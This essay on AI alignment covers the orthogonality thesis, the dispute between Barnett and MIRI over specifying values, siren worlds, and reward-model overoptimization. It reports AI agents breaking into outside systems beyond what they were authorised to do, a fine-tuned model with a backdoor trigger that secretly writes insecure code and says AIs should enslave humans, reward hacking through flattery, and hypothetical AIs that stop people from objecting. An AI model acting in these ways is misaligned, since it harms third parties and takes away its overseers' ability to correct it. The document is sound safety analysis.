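Models trained on human writing seem to represent liberty in some form, but a machine that represents liberty may still have goals that don't involve it. The best-known name for this possibility is the title of a 2013 essay by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*.

In the essay, someone asks a superintelligence to fulfil their values and ends up in a heap of ashes. The machine may have understood the wish perfectly but had no goal that gave it a reason to grant it. The person overlooks this possibility and concludes that the disaster could not have happened, because a superintelligence could not be too stupid to understand the wish or too weak to grant it, and nobody built this one to hate them.

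Bensinger was replying to people like Loosemore, who thought that a machine confused about the meaning of happiness would be too confused to be dangerous. Yudkowsky didn't think the machine would be confused. According to *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, he expected it to learn from people's protests that its programmers now considered its goal a mistake, but to carry on anyway because nobody had programmed it to want what its programmers want.

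An obvious remedy is to build a machine that follows the real meaning of its instructions, then tell it to satisfy our preferences. Bensinger replied that the builders would still have to make it *follow* the meaning as well as understand it. He also doubted that an early version would understand enough for the remedy to work. He thought that programming a machine to fully understand "Be Friendly!" would be at least as difficult as programming friendliness into it directly. Ten years later, that remark became relevant to a dispute about what he and his colleagues had believed.

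### Almost any goal with almost any ability

Bensinger's argument relies on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (4)* states that there is "no necessary connection between high intelligence and benevolence".

A hypothetical machine with two parts shows why someone might believe this. One part predicts what would follow from each available action. The other scores each predicted future, and the machine takes the action with the highest score. Suppose a future gets one point for every person who can leave their employer, spouse or country without asking permission. Putting a minus sign in front of the score would leave the machine's knowledge of liberty unchanged, since the first part would still predict exactly who could leave and who couldn't, but the machine would now use those predictions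 to find the plan that traps the most people.

This shows that knowledge of liberty doesn't logically require respect for it. A serious objection is that it doesn't establish how often the two occur together in machines that people build. A modern network both holds the knowledge and produces the behaviour, and the same training shapes both. It has no separate scoring part that an engineer could reverse.

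Commenters on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a 2023 post by Matthew Barnett, discussed whether a system that understands human values will act on them. One asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and does not have them. Another described a possible view that a language model's ability to do a task is tied to something like wanting to do it, but doubted that current models have motives at all. If ability and motive develop together, a model trained on human writing might be much more likely to end up with human goals than a machine whose goals were picked at random.

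The objection is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, but it shows that we can't infer "a knowledgeable machine probably won't care" from "a knowledgeable machine might not care" without evidence about how training works. Bensinger argued that developers have a motive to increase a machine's intelligence whatever they want, because intelligence helps with nearly every goal. He thought they could easily reward a machine for being smarter, but would find it hard to reward one for giving increasingly correct answers to ethical dilemmas. Developers do now reward models for their answers to ethical questions, but the reward depends on how people or other models rate the answers, so Bensinger's worry about *correct* answers still applies.

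### Consulting the philosophy student

PhilosophyTutor tried to connect knowledge to conduct with a simulated philosophy student. The objection was that the words "tell", "thinks" and "offend" contain nearly the whole problem.

A commenter on *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* then wrote the proposal as eight lines of Python. A function called "checkMorals" returns "False" if the student is offended and "True" otherwise, and the AI carries on if the result is "True". The three difficult steps are notes in square brackets rather than working code: simulate the student's brain, check whether it is offended, and keep doing AI stuff.

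Language models now supply much of what was in the brackets. People can *tell* a model the rule in ordinary English, and it will usually apply the rule as they meant it. A model can predict fairly well how someone who had read Mill would react to a plan, so nobody has to simulate neurons to find out what the student *thinks*. It can also work out whether the student is *offended* by the loss of liberty or by the spelling.

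The student still has to rely on someone's description of the plan, because the Python function never passes the plan to the student. "Match every school leaver with suitable work" and "assign every eighteen-year-old a job for life" could describe the same plan. If the AI that is trying to carry out the plan also writes the description, the student's verdict can be trusted only when that description is honest.

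A second problem is that a model that has learned to follow instructions has only a tendency to follow them, which may fail in situations unlike its training. An "if" statement in a program, by contrast, reliably stops the next line from running when its condition is false. Developers can avoid relying on the model's tendency by having ordinary software block actions until a separate model approves them. This can work well, provided that every action goes through the check and the AI can't interfere with it.

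Yudkowsky's story about the Outcome Pump shows what interference might look like. The pump has an Emergency Regret Button and avoids almost every future in which the user presses it. As things go wrong, you reach for the button, but a flaming beam falls on you before you can press it. Yudkowsky notes that this future scores very highly because you never pressed the button. An AI that treats the student's silence as a goal could also prevent the objection instead of changing the plan.

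### What GPT-4 changed

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, gave sensible answers to many moral questions and usually did what people meant. Some people concluded that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had been wrong to expect machines to have trouble understanding human values. The usual reply was that they had only ever doubted that machines would care about those values.

Barnett agreed with the reply but thought it left something out. He said MIRI's writers had also expected difficulty with what they called value identification, which he described as writing down an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. A machine could understand human values without providing such a function, because it might lie about them or say nothing. GPT-4, however, gives usable answers when questioned. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to ask a successor whether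 an outcome was good and use it as an adequate "human value function". This function would specify what a machine should care about, though it would not make any machine care about it.

Barnett also pointed out that Bensinger's genie pursues exactly the goal its programmers gave it, and the disaster happens because that goal differs from what they intended. On this reading, mistakes in specifying the goal were a large part of the danger. He cited a 2017 talk in which Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this fairly realistic for fictional AI, and said that the first difficulty was everything Mickey had left out of the broom's objective.

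Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He argued that the complexity of human values mattered because all of it had to get into the machine's preferences, and nobody had a reliable way to put anything there. Getting it into the machine's predictions was much easier and did not solve that problem. He compared this to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might be a real part of the machine if anyone could build one, but making them better is no reason to expect that anyone will.

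Much of the argument was about who had said what, and the earlier texts support parts of both accounts.

| Writer | Earlier | In the 2023 dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | In 2007 he wrote that no safe wish is smaller than an entire human morality. In 2010 he praised someone's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. | He had always expected a superintelligence to predict people well. The hard part was shaping its preferences. He had not expected GPT-4. |
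| Bensinger | In 2013 he wrote that a superintelligence should understand our wishes better than we do, but that an early machine's grasp of language "isn't easy or solved". | He and Yudkowsky had not predicted such good language ability so early. He didn't think MIRI had ever considered a function that reports human values an important part of the problem. |
| Soares | His paper on value learning warned that a machine could understand its designers' intentions without acting on them. It also said that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". | He had never argued that understanding was the hard part. Most of the difficulty was in pointing a powerful machine at any chosen goal. |
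| Barnett | In a shorter comment before the post, he based his case on GPT-4 seeming to understand human values. | His case was about a function people can question, and about GPT-4 doing what people mean. |

The MIRI writers were right that they had expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and Barnett never denied it. But their earlier work treats specifying those values as a separate and substantial difficulty. Bensinger's denial is hard to reconcile with an article on the website Arbital, which Barnett thought Yudkowsky had written. The article describes a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns our true notion of value, and says that this "probably solves the whole problem". GPT-4 takes a few paragraphs of text and gives roughly the answer an ordinary person would, so it is not that function. Barnett thought MIRI's essays had implied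 a standard of ordinary human judgment, but the article appears to require much more.

GPT-4's understanding was more surprising for how early it came. In 2013, Bensinger worried that the first version of a machine would be too limited to understand an instruction to be friendly. By 2023, GPT-4 could understand one well enough to discuss the difficulties, though it was far from superintelligent. This removes one obstacle to telling a machine what we want, but we still need to make it act accordingly.

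### Whether a short pointer helps

A commenter summarised Barnett's position as saying that a very short message can now point to roughly human values, because code can simply call GPT and ask what's good. Barnett accepted this as reasonably accurate. In the inequality for program lengths, he was claiming that c, the instruction for getting the judgment out, had shrunk to about a sentence of English.

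One critic objected that code to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers what's good is also short, and that nobody thinks this makes AI safe. Others considered the comparison unfair because a person on the telephone would be slower than a superintelligence and know little about its plans, whereas a language model built into the machine could follow its whole train of thought. The model would therefore give better advice, but the machine would not have to follow it.

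Another commenter made a subtler objection, which is that a better model of the world makes *every* goal easier to point to. What matters is how easy the intended goal is to specify compared with its rivals. Suppose that training favours simpler goals, halving a goal's weight for each extra bit, and that "protect people's liberty" takes 130 bits to specify while "say whatever the raters like" takes 120. The second goal is then about 1,000 times as likely. If a better model of the world cuts these figures to 30 and 20 bits, liberty has become much easier to specify, but the odds against it are exactly the same. (Real training doesn't follow this formula, and nobody has measured the lengths.)

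Soares answered that the hard part had always been finding concepts that remain good guides when a very powerful machine pursues them, not describing a sensible reaction when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. Barnett asked him to name a kind of moral reflection that people could do but models would not be able to do by, say, 2028.

Soares suggested a different test, in which a model trained only on text up to 1990 would have to work out for itself that a superintelligence should aim at something indirect, such as what people would want after careful reflection. He did not expect the coming generation of models to pass, and he warned that even this test would measure the relevant ability only loosely. Models trained only on old texts could make the experiment practical, but the existing ones are probably too weak for a failure to mean much.

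People who replied to Barnett said less about his other evidence, which concerned conduct. He had pointed out that GPT-4 usually *did* what people meant. A year later, he made this his main point and admitted that careless wording had helped people misread the post. In older stories, machines followed instructions too literally, with disastrous results. In one of Bostrom's examples, a machine told to make people smile without interfering with their facial muscles stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. Language models rarely misread instructions in this way.

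A model's good conduct in ordinary use is reassuring only about ordinary use, because a model that wanted to respect people's intentions and one that had merely learned to produce answers they like would both refuse to wire up anyone's brain. Yudkowsky warned in a comment on Bensinger's essay that some flawed designs appear to work while a machine is weaker than people, then fail when it can outwit them. To tell the two kinds of model apart, researchers need situations in which acting well and winning approval lead to different behaviour, or experiments that deliberately change a model's conduct.

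### Changing conduct without removing knowledge

Jan Betley and colleagues carried out such an experiment in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant provides code with security flaws without disclosing them. Then they asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

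On eight selected questions, the researchers classed about 20% of the retrained model's answers as misaligned, and none of the original GPT-4o's. The retrained model's rate was about 6% on a wider set of questions that they had fixed in advance. In some answers, it wrote that AIs should enslave humans, although the retraining had not erased its concept of slavery.

A variation on the experiment separates conduct from knowledge more clearly. The researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when the user's message contained a particular phrase. The model gave misaligned answers to the selected questions about half the time when the phrase was present, and less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent. The network was the same in both cases, so any knowledge of human values it had was still there when it behaved badly. A loss of knowledge therefore cannot explain the misaligned answers,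 although Betley and colleagues did not test the model's knowledge of liberty.

However, the experiment does not support the view that goals and knowledge are independent. In another version, the assistant wrote the same insecure code for a user who had requested it for a computer security class, and the model trained on these examples gave hardly any misaligned answers. The misalignment in the first version apparently spread to other subjects because of what secretly supplying such code implied about the assistant. The model seems to have drawn on what it had learned about bad behaviour in general. If so, training a model to behave well in one area might also improve its conduct elsewhere. Yudkowsky called the result possibly the best AI news of 2025 up to that point for roughly this reason.

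The rates come from short conversations, and the answers had no consequences. An assistant that talks about enslaving people one time in five might not try to do it. But the experiment shows that a small amount of training on a subject that seems unrelated to liberty can change whether a model's answers support it.

### Training on written values

Developers also try to get models to act on the values they understand by writing down the values they want and training the models on them. In January 2026, Anthropic published a long document of this kind, which it calls a constitution and uses in training its Claude models. The document mostly explains Anthropic's reasons instead of giving rules.

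Parts of the constitution are directly about liberty. It asks Claude to weigh people's autonomy and their political and religious freedom, and to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The reasoning is that tyrants have always needed many people to cooperate, and an AI that did their work would remove that check. The 2014 challenge was to define liberty in code, whereas the constitution uses words such as "legitimate" without defining them formally. This can only work if the model already has a fair idea of what they mean.

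Anthropic does not assume that the training will succeed. In the constitution, it asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, because imperfect training could leave a model with mistaken values without the model realising it. A model might be able to explain the whole document and still act on other values. Asking it about the constitution's position on autonomy would test only its knowledge. A better test would be a long task that never mentions autonomy and in which the quickest way to finish is to quietly override someone's choice.

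### Agents that exceed their authority

Models increasingly work as agents, which take many steps on a computer with little supervision, so bad behaviour can now do real damage. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which their agents did things they were not authorised to do, including breaking into outside organisations' systems during security tests.

These cases alone do not show what the agents understood. An agent that attacks an outside company may know the attack is forbidden and do it anyway, which would be a clear example of knowing without caring. But it may also believe that the company is part of the exercise, especially if the test is poorly designed. Or it may have read the limits of its task at the start and failed to apply them hundreds of steps later. The damage would be the same in each case, but better instructions might prevent the mistake about the company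 and do nothing to stop an agent that knew the attack was forbidden.

Investigators can narrow this down by reading the agent's written reasoning, although it may be incomplete or misleading, or by repeating the task with clearer limits to see whether the behaviour stops. They can also show the same model a record of what it did and ask whether the action was authorised. If it correctly answers "no", it was capable of making that judgment, though it may not have done so at the time.

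## Judging futures that were optimised to look good

Suppose a machine obeys a judge of liberty and never acts without the judge's approval. The judge could be a language model, an uploaded philosopher or a panel of people. Researchers have mostly tested such judges on ordinary material, such as real countries, short stories and everyday dilemmas, which nobody selected for its power to mislead. The futures a machine finds by searching for the judge's approval are very different, because the search can favour futures that mislead the judge.

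Suppose a judge scores societies from 0 to 100 and is exactly right about all but one in a million. The exceptions are terrible places that it scores at 100, and no other society scores above 99. A test on 10,000 random societies would have a 99% chance of finding no mistakes. But a machine that searched ten million societies for the highest score would come across about ten exceptions on average, and the chance of it finding none would be about 1 in 22,000. The search would almost certainly return a terrible place with a perfect score.

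The judge is equally accurate in both cases. The test measures how often it is wrong about a typical society, but the search depends on whether it is right about the society it rates highest. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it the target.

Armstrong described marketing worlds as a version of Goodhart's law that applies to inspection. Adding more checks does not avoid the problem. If people rely on a summary score, then automated checks and finally a brief look, the search will find worlds that do well on all three. Armstrong also thought that a truly good world would be at a disadvantage, because its people would not keep announcing their happiness for a possible observer. A commenter suggested calling the problem overfitting, which is when a system learns the accidents of its data instead of the underlying pattern.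 Armstrong disagreed, arguing that the problem is the target itself, human approval, which the search may fit perfectly.

### Searching fewer worlds

In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Armstrong advised choosing at random among acceptable worlds. This relies on siren and marketing worlds being rare, which he expected because they need very specific features. He also suggested searching fewer worlds. A thousand random worlds would almost certainly include no siren world, but also no world worth having. He guessed that finding good ones would take at least a trillion, and each additional world also makes finding a siren or marketing world more likely.

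Armstrong proposed getting good worlds from a small search by considering only futures that follow from decisions people actually face. Suppose there are 25 important yes-or-no decisions, such as which of 25 very different AIs to switch on, or which shares to buy and which charities to support. Each decision doubles the number of possible futures, giving 2^25, or 33,554,432. Armstrong thought a set this small was unlikely to include a marketing world, and much more likely than 33 million random worlds to include an acceptable one.

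This search is still too large for a person. An inspector who spent one minute on each future and worked without a break would need about 64 years, so a machine would have to do most of the inspecting.

Armstrong's example also requires that none of the 25 AIs is trying to pass the inspection. A commenter showed that this would be hard to guarantee. The inspector might be deciding whether to buy shares in a small company that years later builds a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The machine could work out that impressing the inspector would make it more likely to exist, so it might cover the Earth with billboards that argue persuasively for building it. The inspector would read one while looking at the predicted future, and then build the machine, whatever the decision was about. If this can happen, the procedure is dangerous even for trivial decisions, such as which shoelace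 to tie first.

The number of worlds that are safe to search depends on how rare the bad ones are. Another commenter compared the search to pressing a button that pays you but has a one in five million chance of killing you each time. A few presses might be worth the money, but someone who pressed it 33,554,432 times would have about a 0.1% chance of surviving.

In the comments, Armstrong used much smaller rates, supposing that 1 world in 10^100 is acceptable and 1 in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. The machine takes the highest-scoring world in a random sample, which is always a siren or marketing world if the sample contains one.

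| Worlds in the sample | Acceptable worlds expected | Chance of at least one siren or marketing world |
|---|---|---|
| 10^101 | 10 | 1 in 10^19 |
| 10^110 | 10^10 | 1 in 10^10 |
| 10^120 | 10^20 | 63% |

A sample of 10^110 worlds should therefore hold about ten billion acceptable worlds and almost certainly no traps.

One commenter could not see how a smaller sample helped, since the expected proportion of traps is the same in any random sample. The proportion is the same, but the machine picks the top-ranked world in the sample, so a single siren among ten billion acceptable worlds is enough to ruin the result. Another commenter suggested that the machine stop at the first world that passed. Then only the proportion would matter, and the chance of ending up with a trap would be 1 in 10^20, however long the search took. Armstrong agreed that this was better than his own version.

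Armstrong made up these rates for illustration, and a commenter challenged the assumption that traps are rare. The commenter argued that an AI's makers are more likely to get its values slightly wrong than exactly right, and that the resulting future might still look excellent to an inspector. Armstrong replied only that this was an interesting thought. If there were ten such futures for every good one, stopping at the first world that passed would pick a bad one about 91% of the time. An AI with slightly wrong values might produce the comfortable society that assigns jobs and marriages.

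Other commenters doubted that the highest-scoring world would be especially bad, since inspection criteria are people's best estimate of what is good. One argued that even if the estimate were useless for comparing worlds that had already passed a lower standard, the world it ranked highest should on average be no worse than a random world from that group. Another was horrified by any remedy that amounts to pursuing the wrong goal less effectively.

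*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to take that remedy seriously. It compares an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings or its designers' wishes with one that knows its surroundings perfectly but maximises a goal unrelated to those wishes. The first is like a humanoid robot with an untrained network, which falls over and lies there. The second, if it is superintelligent, rearranges the world to suit its goal. The paper considers settings where nearly all possible outcomes are close to worthless and the present world is far better. In these settings, the first agent's random actions leave people with roughly the world they have, but the second agent in effect picks a new world at random, which is almost certainly a catastrophe.

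Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and also produces valuable outcomes. This result supports Armstrong's advice, but someone would still have to find the right amount for a real machine.

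### Whether good things come together

Armstrong had a simpler reason to expect the highest-scoring world to be bad. The world with the most bananas probably has no apples, because resources used to grow bananas can't be used to grow apples. PhilosophyTutor implied the opposite with the car example, that good things occur together.

PhilosophyTutor argued that the parts of a society can't be varied independently, because people have to bring the society about and live in it. Low abortion rates, for instance, tend to go with low rates of poverty and sexism. PhilosophyTutor added that perfecting everything on a list while ruining everything else would take extra work. Armstrong answered that there may well be worlds with a lot of both A and B, but the world with the most A need not be one of them.

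To see what the disagreement depends on, suppose a society has 100 units of effort to divide between good A, which the machine's instructions mention, and good B, which they leave out. The true value of the result is √A + √B, so each extra unit of a good adds less value than the one before.

| What the machine does | A | B | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises A | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Maximises A, but B must be at least 1% of A | 99.0 | 1.0 | 10.9 |
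| Maximises A, but B must be at least half of A | 66.7 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| Divides the effort evenly, which is the best possible | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |

If the two goods are linked as strongly as in the third row, the machine achieves about 99% of the best possible value without anyone mentioning B, but a weak link hardly helps.

The example also shows why good things can seem more closely linked than they are. If countries divide their units evenly between A and B, a country with 50 units has 25 of each, and a country with 100 has 50 of each. Someone who compared many such countries would find that A and B always rise together and might conclude that B needs no protection. But a machine with 100 units can raise A above 50 only by taking units from B. PhilosophyTutor's observation about abortion and poverty is evidence about societies that people run with mixed aims, and a society that a machine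 runs to maximise one number could be very different.

Some links between liberty and other good outcomes may also depend on human limitations. Amartya Sen argued that democracies with a free press avoid famines, partly because journalists report hunger that officials would prefer to ignore. Under human governments, the absence of famine is therefore some evidence of a free press. A superintelligent ruler could track the food supply in detail and would not need journalists to report hunger.

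Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result about goals that leave something out. They made the following assumptions:

1. People care about several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better if the others stay the same.
2. Limited resources determine which states of the world are possible, and more of any attribute always uses more resources.
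3. The machine's goal depends on only some of the attributes. It increases with each of these and never changes.
4. The machine eventually pushes its goal as high as it can go.
5. For any level of value, the possible states that reach it form what mathematicians call a compact set. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable.
6. At least one attribute that the goal leaves out can fall low enough.

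For any level of value, however terrible, the machine will eventually bring the world down to that level or below if the minimum for an omitted attribute is low enough. This is easiest to see when the world settles into a final state. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum there, the machine could reduce it a little and use the resources for something its goal does mention.

In the example with 100 units, B cannot fall below zero, so the damage stops at a value of 10. Damage can be unlimited only if some attribute can keep getting worse, as freedom from pain perhaps can.

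The second assumption also excludes the links that PhilosophyTutor had in mind. If more of anything always uses more resources, a society can always have less of anything, down to the minimum. A rule that B must be at least half of A breaks this assumption. When A is 60, cutting B from 40 to 20 would save resources, but the rule makes the resulting society impossible. The theorem therefore shows how much harm an incomplete goal can do if the goods are not linked, but not whether they are linked.

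Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied remedies. One is for the machine to keep every attribute omitted from its goal exactly as it was. Any gain in its goal is then a real gain, but this is difficult when nobody has a list of the omitted attributes. Another is for people to update the goal at regular intervals. Suppose society starts with 10 units of A and 90 of B, which gives a value of 12.6. A machine that maximises A raises the value until it reaches 14.1 at 50 units of each, and after that it lowers the value. Changing the goal at that point would keep the whole benefit.

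They prove that this kind of updating works if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and leaves people able to change its goal. When B is liberty, people must also notice that they are losing it, and a machine that shapes their wishes might prevent that.

### Learned judges under pressure

One commenter on Armstrong's post asked how anyone could search through future universes, given the computing power required. Armstrong replied that an AI might instead simulate the consequences of its own choice and ask people to approve them. AI developers already do a much smaller search of this kind on text. They train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then look for answers that it scores highly.

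Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this search becomes more intense. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and check smaller judges with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. In one version, called best-of-n, they had a language model write n answers and kept the one that a small judge scored highest. In another, they trained the language model to produce answers that the small judge scored highly. As they optimised harder for the small judge's score, the large model's score first rose and then fell.

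For best-of-n, the improvement in the true score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d is how far the selected answers are from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the small judge. The improvement is greatest at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this curve after trying values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

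Ordinary noise cannot explain the fall. Suppose the judge's score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution. The expected quality of an answer that scores s points above average is then

s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

above average. If quality and error vary by the same amount, an answer that scores 10 points above average is on average 5 points better. That is disappointing, but a higher score still always means a higher expected quality. A fall requires errors of another kind, such as rare mistakes so large that they fill the top of the ranking. Image classifiers seem to make such mistakes. A LessWrong reader who had seen pictures with the maximum possible score for "cat" recalled mutants with three faces and five eyes.

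Removing the separate judge does not solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports similar results for methods that train a language model directly on human preferences. These results fitted well to a curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning, with GPT-4's choices used in place of the true score. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), attributes the growing gap between measured and true quality to longer answers, flattery and made-up reasoning.

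More training data for the judge helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) treated the verdicts of a 70-billion-parameter judge as the truth and trained judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. Each trained judge then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The largest true improvement a judge achieved at its best number of answers grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

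Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. Doubling √(log M) from its value at 600 would take about 130 billion comparisons. For the smallest judge, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The pattern held when Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels. They mention earlier work that reduced the harm from over-optimisation by combining several judges or scoring answers more pessimistically.

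Armstrong's search through 25 decisions is larger than any of these. Researchers usually measure the intensity of a best-of-n search by ln n − (n − 1)/n. This is 8 for the 8,192 answers that Aouad and colleagues used, 10 for Gao and colleagues' 60,000, and 16 for Armstrong's 33,554,432 futures. The comparison is rough, because futures that follow from ordinary human decisions might contain fewer traps than a language model's answers. But if learned judges of text can go wrong in the two smaller searches, it is hard to be confident that a learned judge of societies would be safe with 33 million futures.

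The experiments usually treat another network's ratings as the truth, so they mostly show one network's ratings differing from another's. They also concern general preferences between answers, and none tests liberty. A more direct test would have a model write many thousands of descriptions of societies, have a second model pick the one it rates freest, and give people plenty of time to decide whether they agree. If people agreed less as the number of descriptions grew, the second model would be failing in the way Armstrong feared.

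### Futures that honest judges would approve

A siren world fools its inspectors by hiding something from them. But *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that even inspectors who see everything and sincerely approve could easily be wrong.

Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. People can choose among many cultures, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. Most people would probably approve of this future, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that it would be "mostly great", which they define as having at least half the value of the best future humanity could realistically achieve.

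Its inhabitants might treat digital minds as property and see nothing wrong with it. They might fill the world with beings who feel constant bliss but have no autonomy, which is ideal on some theories of well-being and nearly worthless on others. They might also engineer their own and their children's preferences until everyone was satisfied with a mediocre life, much as the authority does in the comfortable society. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people in the past, sometimes including the victims, often failed to see the wrong in slavery or the subjugation of women.

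They use a simple model to explain how one flaw could do so much damage. Suppose a future has five independent features, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and its total value is their product. The average feature is 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. A society that scored 0.9 on four features and 0.1 on liberty would average 0.74 across the five, but its total value would be about 0.07.

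This result depends heavily on the features being independent, and PhilosophyTutor denied that the things people value are independent. With five independent features, only about 1 future in 1,300 is worth more than 0.5. If all five features always had the same value as each other, about 1 in 8 would be. Good futures would still be in the minority, but nobody would have to get every feature right separately.

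Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value by which gambles are worth taking, so a future is worth less than half of the best one if an even chance of the best future or extinction would be better. If the common-sense utopia falls below that line, we should give it up for a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance that everyone dies, which many people would reject. They admit that their view is not intuitively obvious, but argue that most plausible moral theories support it. For example, on theories where value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses well, a perfect society throughout our galaxy would achieve only one part in 20 billion of what is possible. Someone who cares mainly about whether people live freely and well has little reason to accept such a theory.

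One might also object that if liberty depends on human judgment, a flaw that nobody would recognise even after long reflection is not a flaw. But people might never do that reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that the first generation with enough power could permanently lock in its unexamined values.

A reader replying to *how hard to achieve is eutopia*, a LessWrong post that summarises the essay, worried that whoever controls the first superintelligence might prefer a future in which they can bully everyone else, and might not care about the arguments. The reader accepted that people disagree about the best future and thought it plausible that humanity hasn't thought the question through. One of the essay's authors wrote in the same discussion that the questions matter, but that the work is exploratory and it is still unclear how much progress anyone can make.

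The people of the common-sense utopia are also free to do almost anything, but its description leaves out whether anyone could take that freedom away. If a kind superintelligence could, they would be in the same position as the people of the Culture, free from interference but not from domination. Judges who thought of liberty only as non-interference could know all about the machine's power and still approve, so giving them more information would not change their verdict.
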